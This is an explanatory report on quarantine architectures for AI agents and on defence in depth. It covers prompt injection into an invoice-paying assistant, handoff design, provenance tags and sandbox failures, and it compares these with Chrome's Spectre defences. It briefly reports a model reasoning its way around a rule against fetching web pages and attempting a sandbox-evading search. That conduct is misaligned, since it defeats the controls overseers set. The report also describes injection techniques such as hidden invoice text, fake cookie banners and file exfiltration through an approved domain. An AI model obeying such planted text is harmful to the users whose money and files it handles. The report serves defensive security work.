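# When a quarantine design replaces other safeguards: defence in depth and the need for layers that fail for different reasons

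## Quarantine designs and defence in depth

A quarantine design is a software architecture that confines untrusted content or code to a part of the system that has no access to valuable data or actions. Web browsers use one to keep a hostile page away from the rest of the computer, and since 2023 developers have adapted the idea to AI assistants that read email, browse the web and run programs. Defence in depth is the older principle of placing several safeguards between an attacker and anything worth protecting, so that if one fails, the others can still stop the attack. Each safeguard, such as a filter, a permission rule or an approval prompt, is called a control.

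A quarantine is compatible with defence in depth because it can be one control among several. The two conflict when a team treats the quarantine as a reason to remove existing controls.

### Prompt injection

Assistants need a quarantine because of prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text planted in other content and follows it as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Security researchers call this attack indirect because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something the system will later process.

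The harm from prompt injection grows once the model has tools, meaning functions that let it send email, query a database or move money. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, therefore treat injection as an authorisation problem, in which the transfer an agent makes matters more than any sentence it writes.

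Older software had a similar problem. A website that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database query lets the visitor write part of the query, an attack called SQL injection after the database language. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before the visitor's text goes in, so the database cannot run that text as a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this defence depends on SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them.

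Developers mark the parts of a model's input with delimiters and role labels such as "user" or "tool". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which speaker a model internally attributes a passage to. The models attributed passages by how they sounded rather than by their labels, so a command on a web page that sounded like the user registered as the user's. The researchers' attack planted forged reasoning in prompts and tool outputs, and the models treated this reasoning as their own. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with a baseline near zero.

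Whether this can be repaired completely is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any architecture that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without an enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out a defence that fails once in a million attempts, or a new kind of model with the separation built in.

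Models have become much harder to fool. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives benchmark results from July 2026 for attackers allowed fifteen attempts: they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its hopeful title on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 worked. Schneier concludes that prevention remains impossible in general, although blocking improves in specific cases. That seems the better reading for a system that handles money, because an attacker can send a sixteenth email with almost no effort. Narisetty and colleagues report that attackers on coding tasks succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and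 63.0% with a hundred.

### Two kinds of quarantine

Even if a model sometimes obeys the wrong person, a designer can limit the consequences. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant between two language models. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The acting model, which Willison called the Privileged LLM, plans, calls tools and never sees untrusted content. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries requests between them.

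In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The acting model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1 without having received its contents. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the acting model sends a command to show VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email may corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the acting model, which has access to the tools.

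The handoff is whatever may pass from the quarantined part to the acting part. Willison allowed only answers from a fixed set of categories to cross directly, because the controller can check that an answer is in the set. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, it fails if a user pastes hostile text into the chat, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the acting model wastes the whole effort.

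Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, extends the pattern. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks at each step where the data is going. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded.

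The other kind of quarantine confines code. A coding agent writes programs and runs them, so its developers put it in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The sandbox enforces these limits from outside the model, so the model cannot remove them by persuasion.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two incidents that show the difference between a written rule and a sandbox. In one, the model's instructions forbade it to fetch web pages with command-line tools, but it reasoned its way around the rule and fetched a page. In the other, an earlier snapshot of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick similar to one that another Anthropic model had exploited in some training environments. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the weakness that those environments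 had. Neither incident involved prompt injection, but a sandbox has to hold whatever the reason for the misbehaviour.

### Defence in depth

"Defence in depth" comes from military planning. An army that defends in depth prepares further positions behind its front line, so that an attacker who breaks through meets fresh resistance. Nuclear engineers adopted the term for reactor safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to mean multiple independent and redundant layers of protection, on the assumption that people and machines will sometimes fail. Its 1980 fire rules, for example, require a plant to prevent fires, to detect and extinguish those that start anyway, and to ensure that a fire nobody puts out promptly cannot stop the reactor from shutting down safely. In computing, the US National Security Agency promoted the same approach to protecting networks and data.

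Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply defence in depth to AI agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They argue that layers should be varied as well as redundant because no current defence offers a formal guarantee. Their proposed framework centres on a quarantine. A short-lived agent deals with outside services and disappears when the task ends, while a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with the outside. The framework also places other controls around the short-lived agent. One component trims the personal data it receives, a rule-based firewall checks its traffic, and a filter screens its answers before they reach the persistent agent.

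The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason of the University of Manchester set out in 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that shift and change size over time. When a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice usually stops it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

This picture is reassuring only if the holes in one slice are unrelated to the holes in the next, so that they rarely line up by chance. But an attacker who knows the defences can look for holes that line up, and a common cause (one fault, assumption or attack that defeats several controls at once) can open a hole through every slice. This report therefore counts a control as a layer only if it still has a real chance of stopping an attack after the other controls have failed. Two filters that miss the same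 attacks count as one layer. The same concern appears in nuclear regulation, where the Commission's guidance calls for checking whether a proposed change to a plant would weaken the independence of the barriers or introduce a new common cause.

### An assistant that pays invoices

In this example, an assistant reads a company's email and pays its invoices. Attackers already target such systems. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda advised combining several controls, including human approval for payments. The company in this example has five controls.

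| Control | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Scans incoming email for text that looks like an instruction to an AI system | A trained classifier |
| Quarantined reader | Reads the invoice and returns typed fields: supplier (from a fixed register), invoice number, amount, due date, bank account | A language model without tools, and a format check |
| List of permitted payees | Blocks payment to any account that finance staff have not entered | Ordinary code and a list that neither model can edit |
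| Human approval | Shows each payment to an employee before money moves | A person's attention |
| Activity log | Records emails, extracted fields, tool calls and approvals | Ordinary code, and someone who reads the log |

An attacker sends a company an invoice for $4,200 in the name of its real stationery supplier. The visible text gives a new bank account. In white text on a white background, the attacker adds that the payment is overdue and that the assistant should skip any confirmation.

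The filter would catch a crude version of this, such as a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. David C warns against relying on such blocking because an attacker can rephrase the instruction endlessly. Here the hidden text reads like an ordinary reminder from an accounts department, so the filter lets it through.

The hidden text may well deceive the quarantined reader. But the reader has no tools, and the format check accepts only the five fields, so the instruction to skip confirmation cannot reach the acting model. The attacker's bank account number does get through, because it is a valid account number. The acting model then requests a $4,200 payment to the attacker, even though the quarantine has worked as designed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this limit on any separation of instructions from data: false data can still misdirect an agent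 that has followed no injected instruction, for instance through the values it passes to a tool.

Ordinary code compares the account with the list of permitted payees, finds no match and blocks the payment. This usually stops the attack, because nothing in an email can alter the list.

But suppose a clerk added the new account last week, after a telephone call from the same fraudster. The request then goes to an employee for approval. An attentive employee notices the changed bank details and rings the supplier on the number in the contract, but a tired one who has already handled forty requests that afternoon just clicks "OK". Willison expected people to approve requests without checking them if an assistant asked permission for everything. The problem, usually called approval fatigue, is that people pay less attention as they have to approve more actions.

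The log cannot recover the money once the employee has clicked and the payment has gone out. But a reviewer who reads it the next morning can see that a supplier's account changed shortly before a payment, perhaps in time to call the bank and certainly in time to hold the next invoice. The log can also help before any money is lost. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, as David C notes, so failed tool calls may expose the early attempts. If the list blocks a payment, the reviewer has reason to examine the supplier's email closely the next day.

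The company can lose most of this protection in three steps, each of which looks sensible at the time. First, it adopts the quarantined reader, which is an improvement. Second, it drops other controls. The team switches off the filter because the acting model no longer reads email. New suppliers complain about delays, so the team lets the assistant add payees itself and limits human approval to payments above $10,000. The log keeps running, but nobody is assigned to read it. The third step is a slip, meaning a bug, misconfiguration or small design change in one component. In this case, a developer adds a free-text "notes" field to the reader's output so that the assistant can answer questions about deliveries. An instruction in the next malicious invoice reaches the acting model through the notes, and the model adds the attacker's account to the payee list and pays it $4,200, with no control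 left to stop the transfer.

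## How the handoff works and how one slip widens it

A developer broke the invoice assistant's quarantine by adding one text field to the reader's output. Tracing a value from the email to the payment shows why that change can do so much damage.

### From the email to the payment

The quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in a form with five fields. Most language model providers offer structured outputs, a feature that forces the model's answer to fit a form the developer has defined. Suppose the model returns supplier 112, invoice number 00020817, amount 4200.00, due date 31 October 2026 and a ten-digit account number. A validator, which is ordinary code, then checks each field. The supplier must be in the register, the amount must be a positive number, the date must exist, and the account number must have the right length and check digits. If any field fails, the validator rejects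 the form.

The controller can deliver the accepted values in two ways. It can put them in the acting model's prompt, so the model can reason about them and, for example, schedule the payment for Friday because the invoice is due on Saturday. Or it can store them in opaque variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern, and give the acting model only their names. In both cases, the acting model requests a tool call, here a payment of the stated amount to the stated account. The controller fills in the values, any remaining controls check the request, and the tool runs.

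The validator can check a value's form but not its truth, so the fraudster's account number passes. Its purpose is to block anything the acting model could mistake for an instruction.

### How much a handoff can carry

One way to compare handoffs is to count the different messages each could deliver. A handoff with N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question.

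| Handoff | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| A date within 90 years | about 32,900 | about 15 bits |
| 200 free printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

The figure for free text assumes the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set, at about 6.6 bits each. Capacity is the upper limit on what an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can choose. One bit lets the attacker pick between two outcomes that the developer has foreseen, while 1,300 bits are enough to write two or three sentences.

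The ceiling applies to each message, so the total grows with the number of messages. An assistant that asks forty yes/no questions about a web page lets the page's author send it up to forty bits. A long list of whole numbers can spell out a sentence, one number per letter.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built handoffs on this principle. The strictest quarantine returns nothing that the acting model can read, so it rules out any task in which that model must make a decision based on untrusted content. Their handoff therefore lets through four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false answers, and choices from a list that the developer has written in advance. It can combine several values, but it caps the length of lists so that nobody can use them to smuggle a coded message. Free text can travel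 only in opaque variables.

The researchers tried this on three agents. The shopping agent uses customer reviews, any of which might be hostile. Its quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. That makes 121 combinations, or just under 7 bits per review. The acting model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review has little effect. The calendar agent receives a list of proposed meeting times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent receives a bug category from a list of about fifty, with file numbers, line numbers and the likely role of each stretch of code.

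| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, typed handoff | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each agent faced only one prepared injection text, which would be a weak test of a filter. Here, no attack succeeded mainly because of the design, since a score of 7 cannot contain a command however the attacker phrases the review. The loss in task performance depended on how much the acting model needed the missing text. Shopping and scheduling lost nothing. Bug fixing lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of plain-language explanation in bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to settle on a form for that agent. If a form leaves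 out something useful, the next developer has a reason to add a field.

### When one bit misleads and when text is harmless

Capacity limits how finely an attacker can steer an agent, but not how much harm the attacker can do. Suppose the payment assistant asks its quarantined model whether the supplier's letter confirms the new bank details. A false "yes" is only one bit, but it can send the whole payment to the wrong account.

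Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The acting model writes a complete plan, with branches for everything that might appear, before any part of the system has seen the screen. A quarantined model then describes the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and ordinary code picks the matching branch. The quarantined model could give a false answer at any branch that depends on the screen. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for plans on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools.

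Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. No instruction reached the acting model, and the agent followed a branch that the acting model had written itself. They call this branch steering. As defences, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion. The comparison stopped the fake banner in one common type of advertisement but not in another. The other models could not reliably catch fake banners without also blocking legitimate pages.

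Text is dangerous only if something downstream treats it as an instruction. A 200-character summary that goes into an opaque variable and then onto the user's screen cannot make the acting model do anything. The user may believe a false summary, which is a separate problem.

However, developers have to check every downstream component that reads the text, including those that are not language models. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect that the attacker can see, such as loading an image. A chat window that automatically fetches any image mentioned in a reply breaks this assumption, because it treats part of the text as an instruction to contact a server.

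Ordinary code can also carry out instructions it finds in text. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL, Google DeepMind's extension of the Dual LLM pattern, with its security policies switched off. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The acting model never saw the file, but in some runs it wrote a program that went through the file's instructions and called the matching tool for each. Two attacks succeeded because the program carried out the instructions in the attacker's text.

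### The notes field and similar slips

Suppose the notes field in the invoice example holds up to 200 characters. A developer can add it with one line of code. Every existing test still passes, because the five original fields work as before. The validator still runs, but it can check only the new field's length and character set, and an English sentence passes both checks.

The original fields carry roughly 100 bits if the company has 500 suppliers, uses eight-digit invoice numbers and ten-digit account numbers, and pays amounts up to $1 million within a year. The notes add another 1,300 bits. More importantly, the acting model now reads prose that a stranger can influence, and it receives that prose from a component of its own system.

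The assistant could have answered questions about deliveries without this. The developer could have added a delivery status with four values (not stated, in stock, dispatched, delayed) and a date, which together carry about 11 bits. Or the developer could have put the notes in an opaque variable for display to the employee who asked. The same slip can also go unnoticed in a field with an innocent name. Suppliers write invoice numbers with letters, slashes and spaces, and a developer who gets tired of rejections may allow any text in the invoice number field.

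Error messages can also carry hostile text to the acting model. The model needs to know when the validator rejects a form, but if the error message quotes the rejected value, the model receives any hostile text in that value. It is safer to send the model a fixed code such as "account number invalid" and record the rejected text only in the log.

Information can also leak out through retries. CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values are secret, but Garby and colleagues point out that it runs inside an ordinary retry loop that does not. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Most systems of this type tolerate losing one bit, but a loop that retries freely can reveal the entire secret one bit at a time.

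A third slip is a validator that repairs bad output. Suppose the quarantined model returns the amount as "4200 (pre-approved)" and the validator strips the words and keeps the number. This repair does little harm, but repairs create two risks. First, if code checks a value and then changes it, the value that moves on is not the one that passed the check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this risk for file paths. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before it checks the path. Second, if a developer uses a language model to do the repair, that model reads the hostile text, so its output needs the same validation as the original. Rejecting the output avoids both risks and leaves the failed attempt in the log for someone to investigate.

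Teams can also trust a summary too much because their own software produced it. In larger systems, a main agent often gives parts of a task to helper models called sub-agents. Anthropic notes that sub-agents can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text. But it warns that attackers gain a new route for injection if a system trusts a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because the output came from "us". Whoever wrote a hostile web page can still influence the system through a summary of it. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, so the summary may even be more persuasive than the page.

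*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to trust. Its system checks the acting model's plan before any tool runs, and it ranks values by origin. Fixed values that the acting model wrote into the plan are the most trusted, followed by values from the user, output from external tools and, last, output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the rank of the least trusted one. Under such a rule, the notes field could still mislead the acting model, but a policy could stop the plan from using the field's contents as a payment recipient.

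### False values in correctly chosen calls

Even if a team avoids all these slips, the attacker's account number is still in the form. This is because separating the two models provides only one of two properties that Foerster and colleagues distinguish. It provides control-flow integrity, which means that the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. It does not provide data-flow security, which would prevent untrusted data from manipulating the values passed to those tools or the answers that select a branch.

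Garby and colleagues sorted all 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. If the user asks only for a summary of recent transactions, for instance, the plan has no call that sends money. The separation between the models generally defeats these attacks by itself. In the other 47 combinations, about a third, the plan may already contain what the attacker needs, as is always the case for an assistant built to pay invoices.

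### Provenance tags and their cost

CaMeL addresses false values by recording where each value came from. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. The tags stay with the value as the plan passes it along. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

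For the invoice assistant, a policy could allow a payment only if the account number came from the user or from the company's own records. The fraudster's account number is tagged as coming from an outside email, so the policy denies the $4,200 payment. This decision doesn't depend on the email's wording, so a more convincing email wouldn't change it.

The same policy also blocks an honest payment to a new supplier whose account number arrived by email. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with each of two models, it completed only 18 of the 48 attack-free runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. The researchers cite a similar result for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules through a programming language's type system. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without policies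 and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

These results look much worse than the 77% completion rate that Narisetty and colleagues report for CaMeL, but the banking tasks are only one of AgentDojo's four suites, 48 runs is a small sample, and Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system. Even so, the loss clearly occurs because many of the tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted source. The loss would be far smaller for a company whose assistant mostly pays known suppliers than for one whose assistant takes its instructions from documents.

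Garby and colleagues try to recover the lost tasks with a step called endorsement, in which the plan marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successes involved the same request, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing endorsement blocks this attack but also rules out legitimate tasks of the same type.

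Two attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' own tests. One was a payment directed by a document, which the developers placed outside the system's threat model. Tags can show that an account number came from an invoice, but not whether the invoice is genuine, because forged and genuine invoices have the same origin. If the user's instruction is to pay whatever the invoice says, telling them apart requires information from another source, such as a list of permitted payees or a call to the supplier on a known number.

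Tags also work only if the software tracks them correctly. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. If the program takes the other branch, the variable keeps its old value and its public tag, even though the unchanged value reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues trace this problem to work from the 1970s. They also mention a rule under which an untrusted value becomes trusted when the program inserts it into longer text. A developer who relied on the tags to make a notes field safe could lose that protection through an ordinary line of code that assembles a message.

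Tags may be of little help to agents that work through a screen. A policy can check a request to send money to a named account, but a request to click at a certain point on the screen is meaningless without information about what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the large commercial models, a loss due to isolation alone.

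### What the machine-checked analysis proves

Dongol examined these designs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The analysis covers 25 small model agents, some of which split the work between two language models. Each is a simplified test case, so its verdict applies to a design idea, not to any product.

Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime checks but never obeys untrusted content. Take two possible values of the user's secrets, s₁ and s₂. An agent leaks this pair if an attacker who sends the same content in both cases sees different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

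agent leaks (s₁, s₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂).

The comparison separates the effect of an injection from disclosures the user wanted. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting reveals information by design, and Dongol does not count that as a security failure.

In the model of the Dual LLM pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that is enough to leak data if the design has no tags. In Dongol's example, the plan reads the user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model to write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the outsider. An injection in the email gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in the reply.

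CaMeL-style tags stop this leak, and the proof holds for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model. The reply depends on the notes, so it carries a private tag and the runtime check blocks it. The check also blocks the honest reply for the same reason, so the outsider never receives anything. Dongol points out that a monitor which denies every call is also relatively secure, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

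The analysis also shows that checking tags on the data is not always enough. In another example, the plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both digits pass the check because they are public constants, but a corrupted answer can depend on the private notes, so the choice of digit reveals one bit about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode, meant to close this gap, that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it. The tagged design also stops being secure if the attacker can see the contents of a refused request, though showing only the name of the refused tool does no harm.

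Dongol shows that if the model would treat nothing that reaches it as an instruction, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, whatever the plan and the runtime checks. This condition depends on the model as well as the handoff, since no filtering could help a model that treated every value as an instruction. Dongol suggests a typed interface with a fixed form as one way to meet the condition. If a developer then adds a notes field, the theorem is still true, but its condition may no longer hold for that system.

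The proofs cover only leaks, not hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent do something harmful without revealing any information, as in the fraudulent $4,200 payment. Relative security also doesn't measure how much an attacker learns. Suppose an agent lets outsiders guess a password and tells them whether each guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole password still satisfies relative security, because an outsider could already tell any two passwords apart with the right guess. Dongol defines a stronger version that rules this out.

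### The same fault in sandboxes

A sandbox confines code instead of text, but it has a handoff too. Settings files, shared folders and network requests all cross its boundary, and a mistake with any of them can let an attacker through even when the sandbox itself works correctly.

Anthropic gives an example from Claude Code, its coding agent. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities, three of which involved code that ran before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings file during start-up, and that file could contain commands to run automatically. The design wrongly treated files on the developer's own computer as safe to process before the question appeared, even though developers regularly download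 other people's projects to review them. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the prompt before it reads or runs a project's settings. It advises others to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

The other example comes from Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and a list of approved domains limits the machine's network traffic. The list has to include Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check let the files through because they were going to an approved domain. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked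 perfectly" and that the data was exfiltrated anyway.

Anthropic had mistakenly treated the list as a set of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as granting access to every function that anyone can reach at that domain, including uploads to other people's accounts. It fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying the machine's own session token, so a request made with an attacker's credentials fails. The proxy must be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

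Narrowing the list further would not remove the problem entirely. One of Dongol's examples permits only requests to a single web address. An injection can still make the agent request that address if a secret has one value and a forbidden address if it has another. Anyone who can observe whether a request went out then learns one bit about the secret.

Anthropic reports that the widely used components of its sandboxes, such as the virtual machine software, have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself to enforce the list failed in the Cowork case. Many handoffs are likely to have the same weakness. A team can adopt a well-tested sandbox, but it usually has to write the handoff itself because the right fields and permissions depend on the task.

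## Why teams remove earlier controls after adopting a quarantine

In the invoice example, the company adopted a quarantined reader and then switched off its filter, relaxed its approvals and stopped reading its log. Teams can lose controls like this in three ways. A team may deliberately give up an older control for speed or convenience because it decides the quarantine has made that control unnecessary. A control may also keep running while the people it depends on gradually stop paying attention. Finally, the isolation itself may stop an older control from working, whether or not anyone intended it.

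When a team deliberately trades away a control, it usually leaves a record, so someone can check later whether the reasons still hold. There is no such record of neglect, and a neglected control looks the same as a working one on a system diagram. When the quarantine's design itself removes a control, the loss can go unnoticed until a customer asks why a familiar tool no longer works.

No survey found so far measures how often teams drop controls in any of these ways. The evidence comes from individual products, chiefly Google's Chrome browser and two of Anthropic's assistants, whose developers published accounts of their own decisions. The accounts describe how controls were dropped and, in part, what happened afterwards. Companies that explain their security decisions in public may take more care over them than most, so these cases may not be typical.

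### Spectre and Chrome's first protections

The best-documented trade followed the disclosure of an attack called Spectre in January 2018. Spectre exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting the result of a check and carrying on before the check finishes. Suppose a web page's program tries to read item 5,000 of a ten-item list. The program checks the list's length first, but if that check has passed many times before, the processor may predict that it will pass again and read whatever lies at that position in memory. The attacker's code can then use that value to choose which entry to load from a table the attacker controls. If the value is 65, it loads entry 65. When the check fails, the processor discards these results, but entry 65 stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory. The attacker times how long each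 entry takes to load, and the fastest one reveals the value. By repeating this, the page can read through memory one byte at a time.

Browsers were an obvious target for Spectre because they run programs written by strangers. Chrome already used several processes (running programs, each with its own memory), but pages from different sites could share one. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, typically ran in the same process as the page around it. Malicious code in such a frame could therefore use Spectre to read the page's cookies and passwords.

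The team behind V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, divides the attack into two steps. The attacker has to get forbidden data into the cache, and then find it there using a clock precise enough to measure timing differences of about a billionth of a second. The team knew of no perfect defence against either step, so Chrome's developers made both harder.

Chrome's developers began by limiting how precisely a page could measure time. They increased the steps of the browser's most precise timer from 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to 100 and added random variation. Together with the other browser makers, they also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets two parts of a page's program use the same block of memory. A page could use this memory to make a clock precise to nanoseconds, by having one part add to a counter as fast as it could while the other read the total.

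The other protection changed the machine code that V8 generates from a page's JavaScript. V8 reserved one of the processor's storage slots to record whether it was following a wrong guess. If it was, the slot held zero, and extra code used that to turn every value read from memory into zero, so the attacker recovered nothing. This slowed Octane, a JavaScript benchmark, by less than 20%. Stopping the processor from guessing at every critical point would have made Octane two to three times slower. *Untrusted code mitigations*, V8's advice for developers who build it into their own products, estimates that the slowdown ranges from negligible on a benchmark of ordinary web applications to 15% on heavy computation.

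### The trade for Site Isolation

Chrome's developers had been working for years on a stronger separation called Site Isolation. It gives each website its own process, so the operating system keeps one site's data out of another site's memory. Spectre still works under Site Isolation, but the memory a hostile page can read should contain little worth stealing.

In July 2018, Reis announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of desktop users, which increased memory use by 10–13%. Reis wrote that, because of the improved protection, Google planned to bring back precise timers and SharedArrayBuffer on desktop computers, and SharedArrayBuffer returned that month. V8's team also turned off the compiler protections by default wherever Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, uses Site Isolation.

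The developers had explained their reasoning beforehand. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (last updated in May 2018) describes the compiler changes as a stopgap until Site Isolation was in place, and says the developers might eventually reverse some or all of them. It also says coarser clocks are unlikely to have much long-term value, partly because web pages can measure time in so many ways that even listing them is difficult.

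V8's team gave a fuller set of reasons against the old protections, and the first was that they were incomplete. An attacker can repeat a measurement until tiny timing differences add up. The team built test attacks with differences of up to 600 microseconds, which are easy to detect using a clock with 100-microsecond resolution, and later found ways to enlarge the difference without limit. It also concluded that software could not effectively block some forms of Spectre, particularly variant 4.

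The protections also slowed pages down and took engineers away from bugs that the team considered much worse, such as those that let an attacker write to memory or run any program. The added code was complicated enough that it might have created new weaknesses. The protections were fragile because testing them was harder than building the attacks. At least once, a later improvement to the compiler effectively undid important protections without anyone deciding to remove them, so keeping a control in the code did not guarantee that it still worked.

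This is a strong case for preferring Site Isolation, but a weaker one for switching off the old protections wherever it was running. Site Isolation separated sites but left some data in the same process as hostile code. The Chromium document acknowledged that processes would "not be perfect compartments" and called for several kinds of defence against the remaining attacks. The old protections had provided some defence against those attacks that Site Isolation did not replace.

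A control may also protect against threats other than the one that led the team to replace it with a quarantine. Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks* describes an unrelated attack called GLitch, which used precise timers in the browser's graphics features to help corrupt data in memory. Chromium's developers had disabled some of these timers too. They planned to restore the timers once Site Isolation was on by default, but only at a precision low enough to hinder GLitch.

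V8's team set the compiler default to leave the protections off on platforms where it assumed that the surrounding product would isolate untrusted code in its own process. A company that builds V8 into its own desktop program without such isolation could inherit that default and have neither safeguard. V8's advice explains this, but an earlier version didn't mention the exception, so a developer who had read only that version would still expect protection by default.

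### What Spook.js found

Chrome assigns processes by site rather than by web address, and it treats addresses as one site if they share a registered domain. A university's staff portal and its students' personal pages therefore usually count as the same site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) acknowledges that the design does not stop attacks between such pages. Up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that lets pages on related addresses interact as if they had the same address, and separating those addresses could break the pages.

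Two years later, Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues exploited this gap in *Spook.js*. They placed attack code on a personal page at a university and opened the university's staff portal in other tabs. Chrome put the pages in one process, and the attack code read the contact details and bank account number on the portal. It also read login details that a password manager had filled in automatically. On Intel processors, the attack recovered roughly 400 to 600 bytes per second with at least 96% accuracy.

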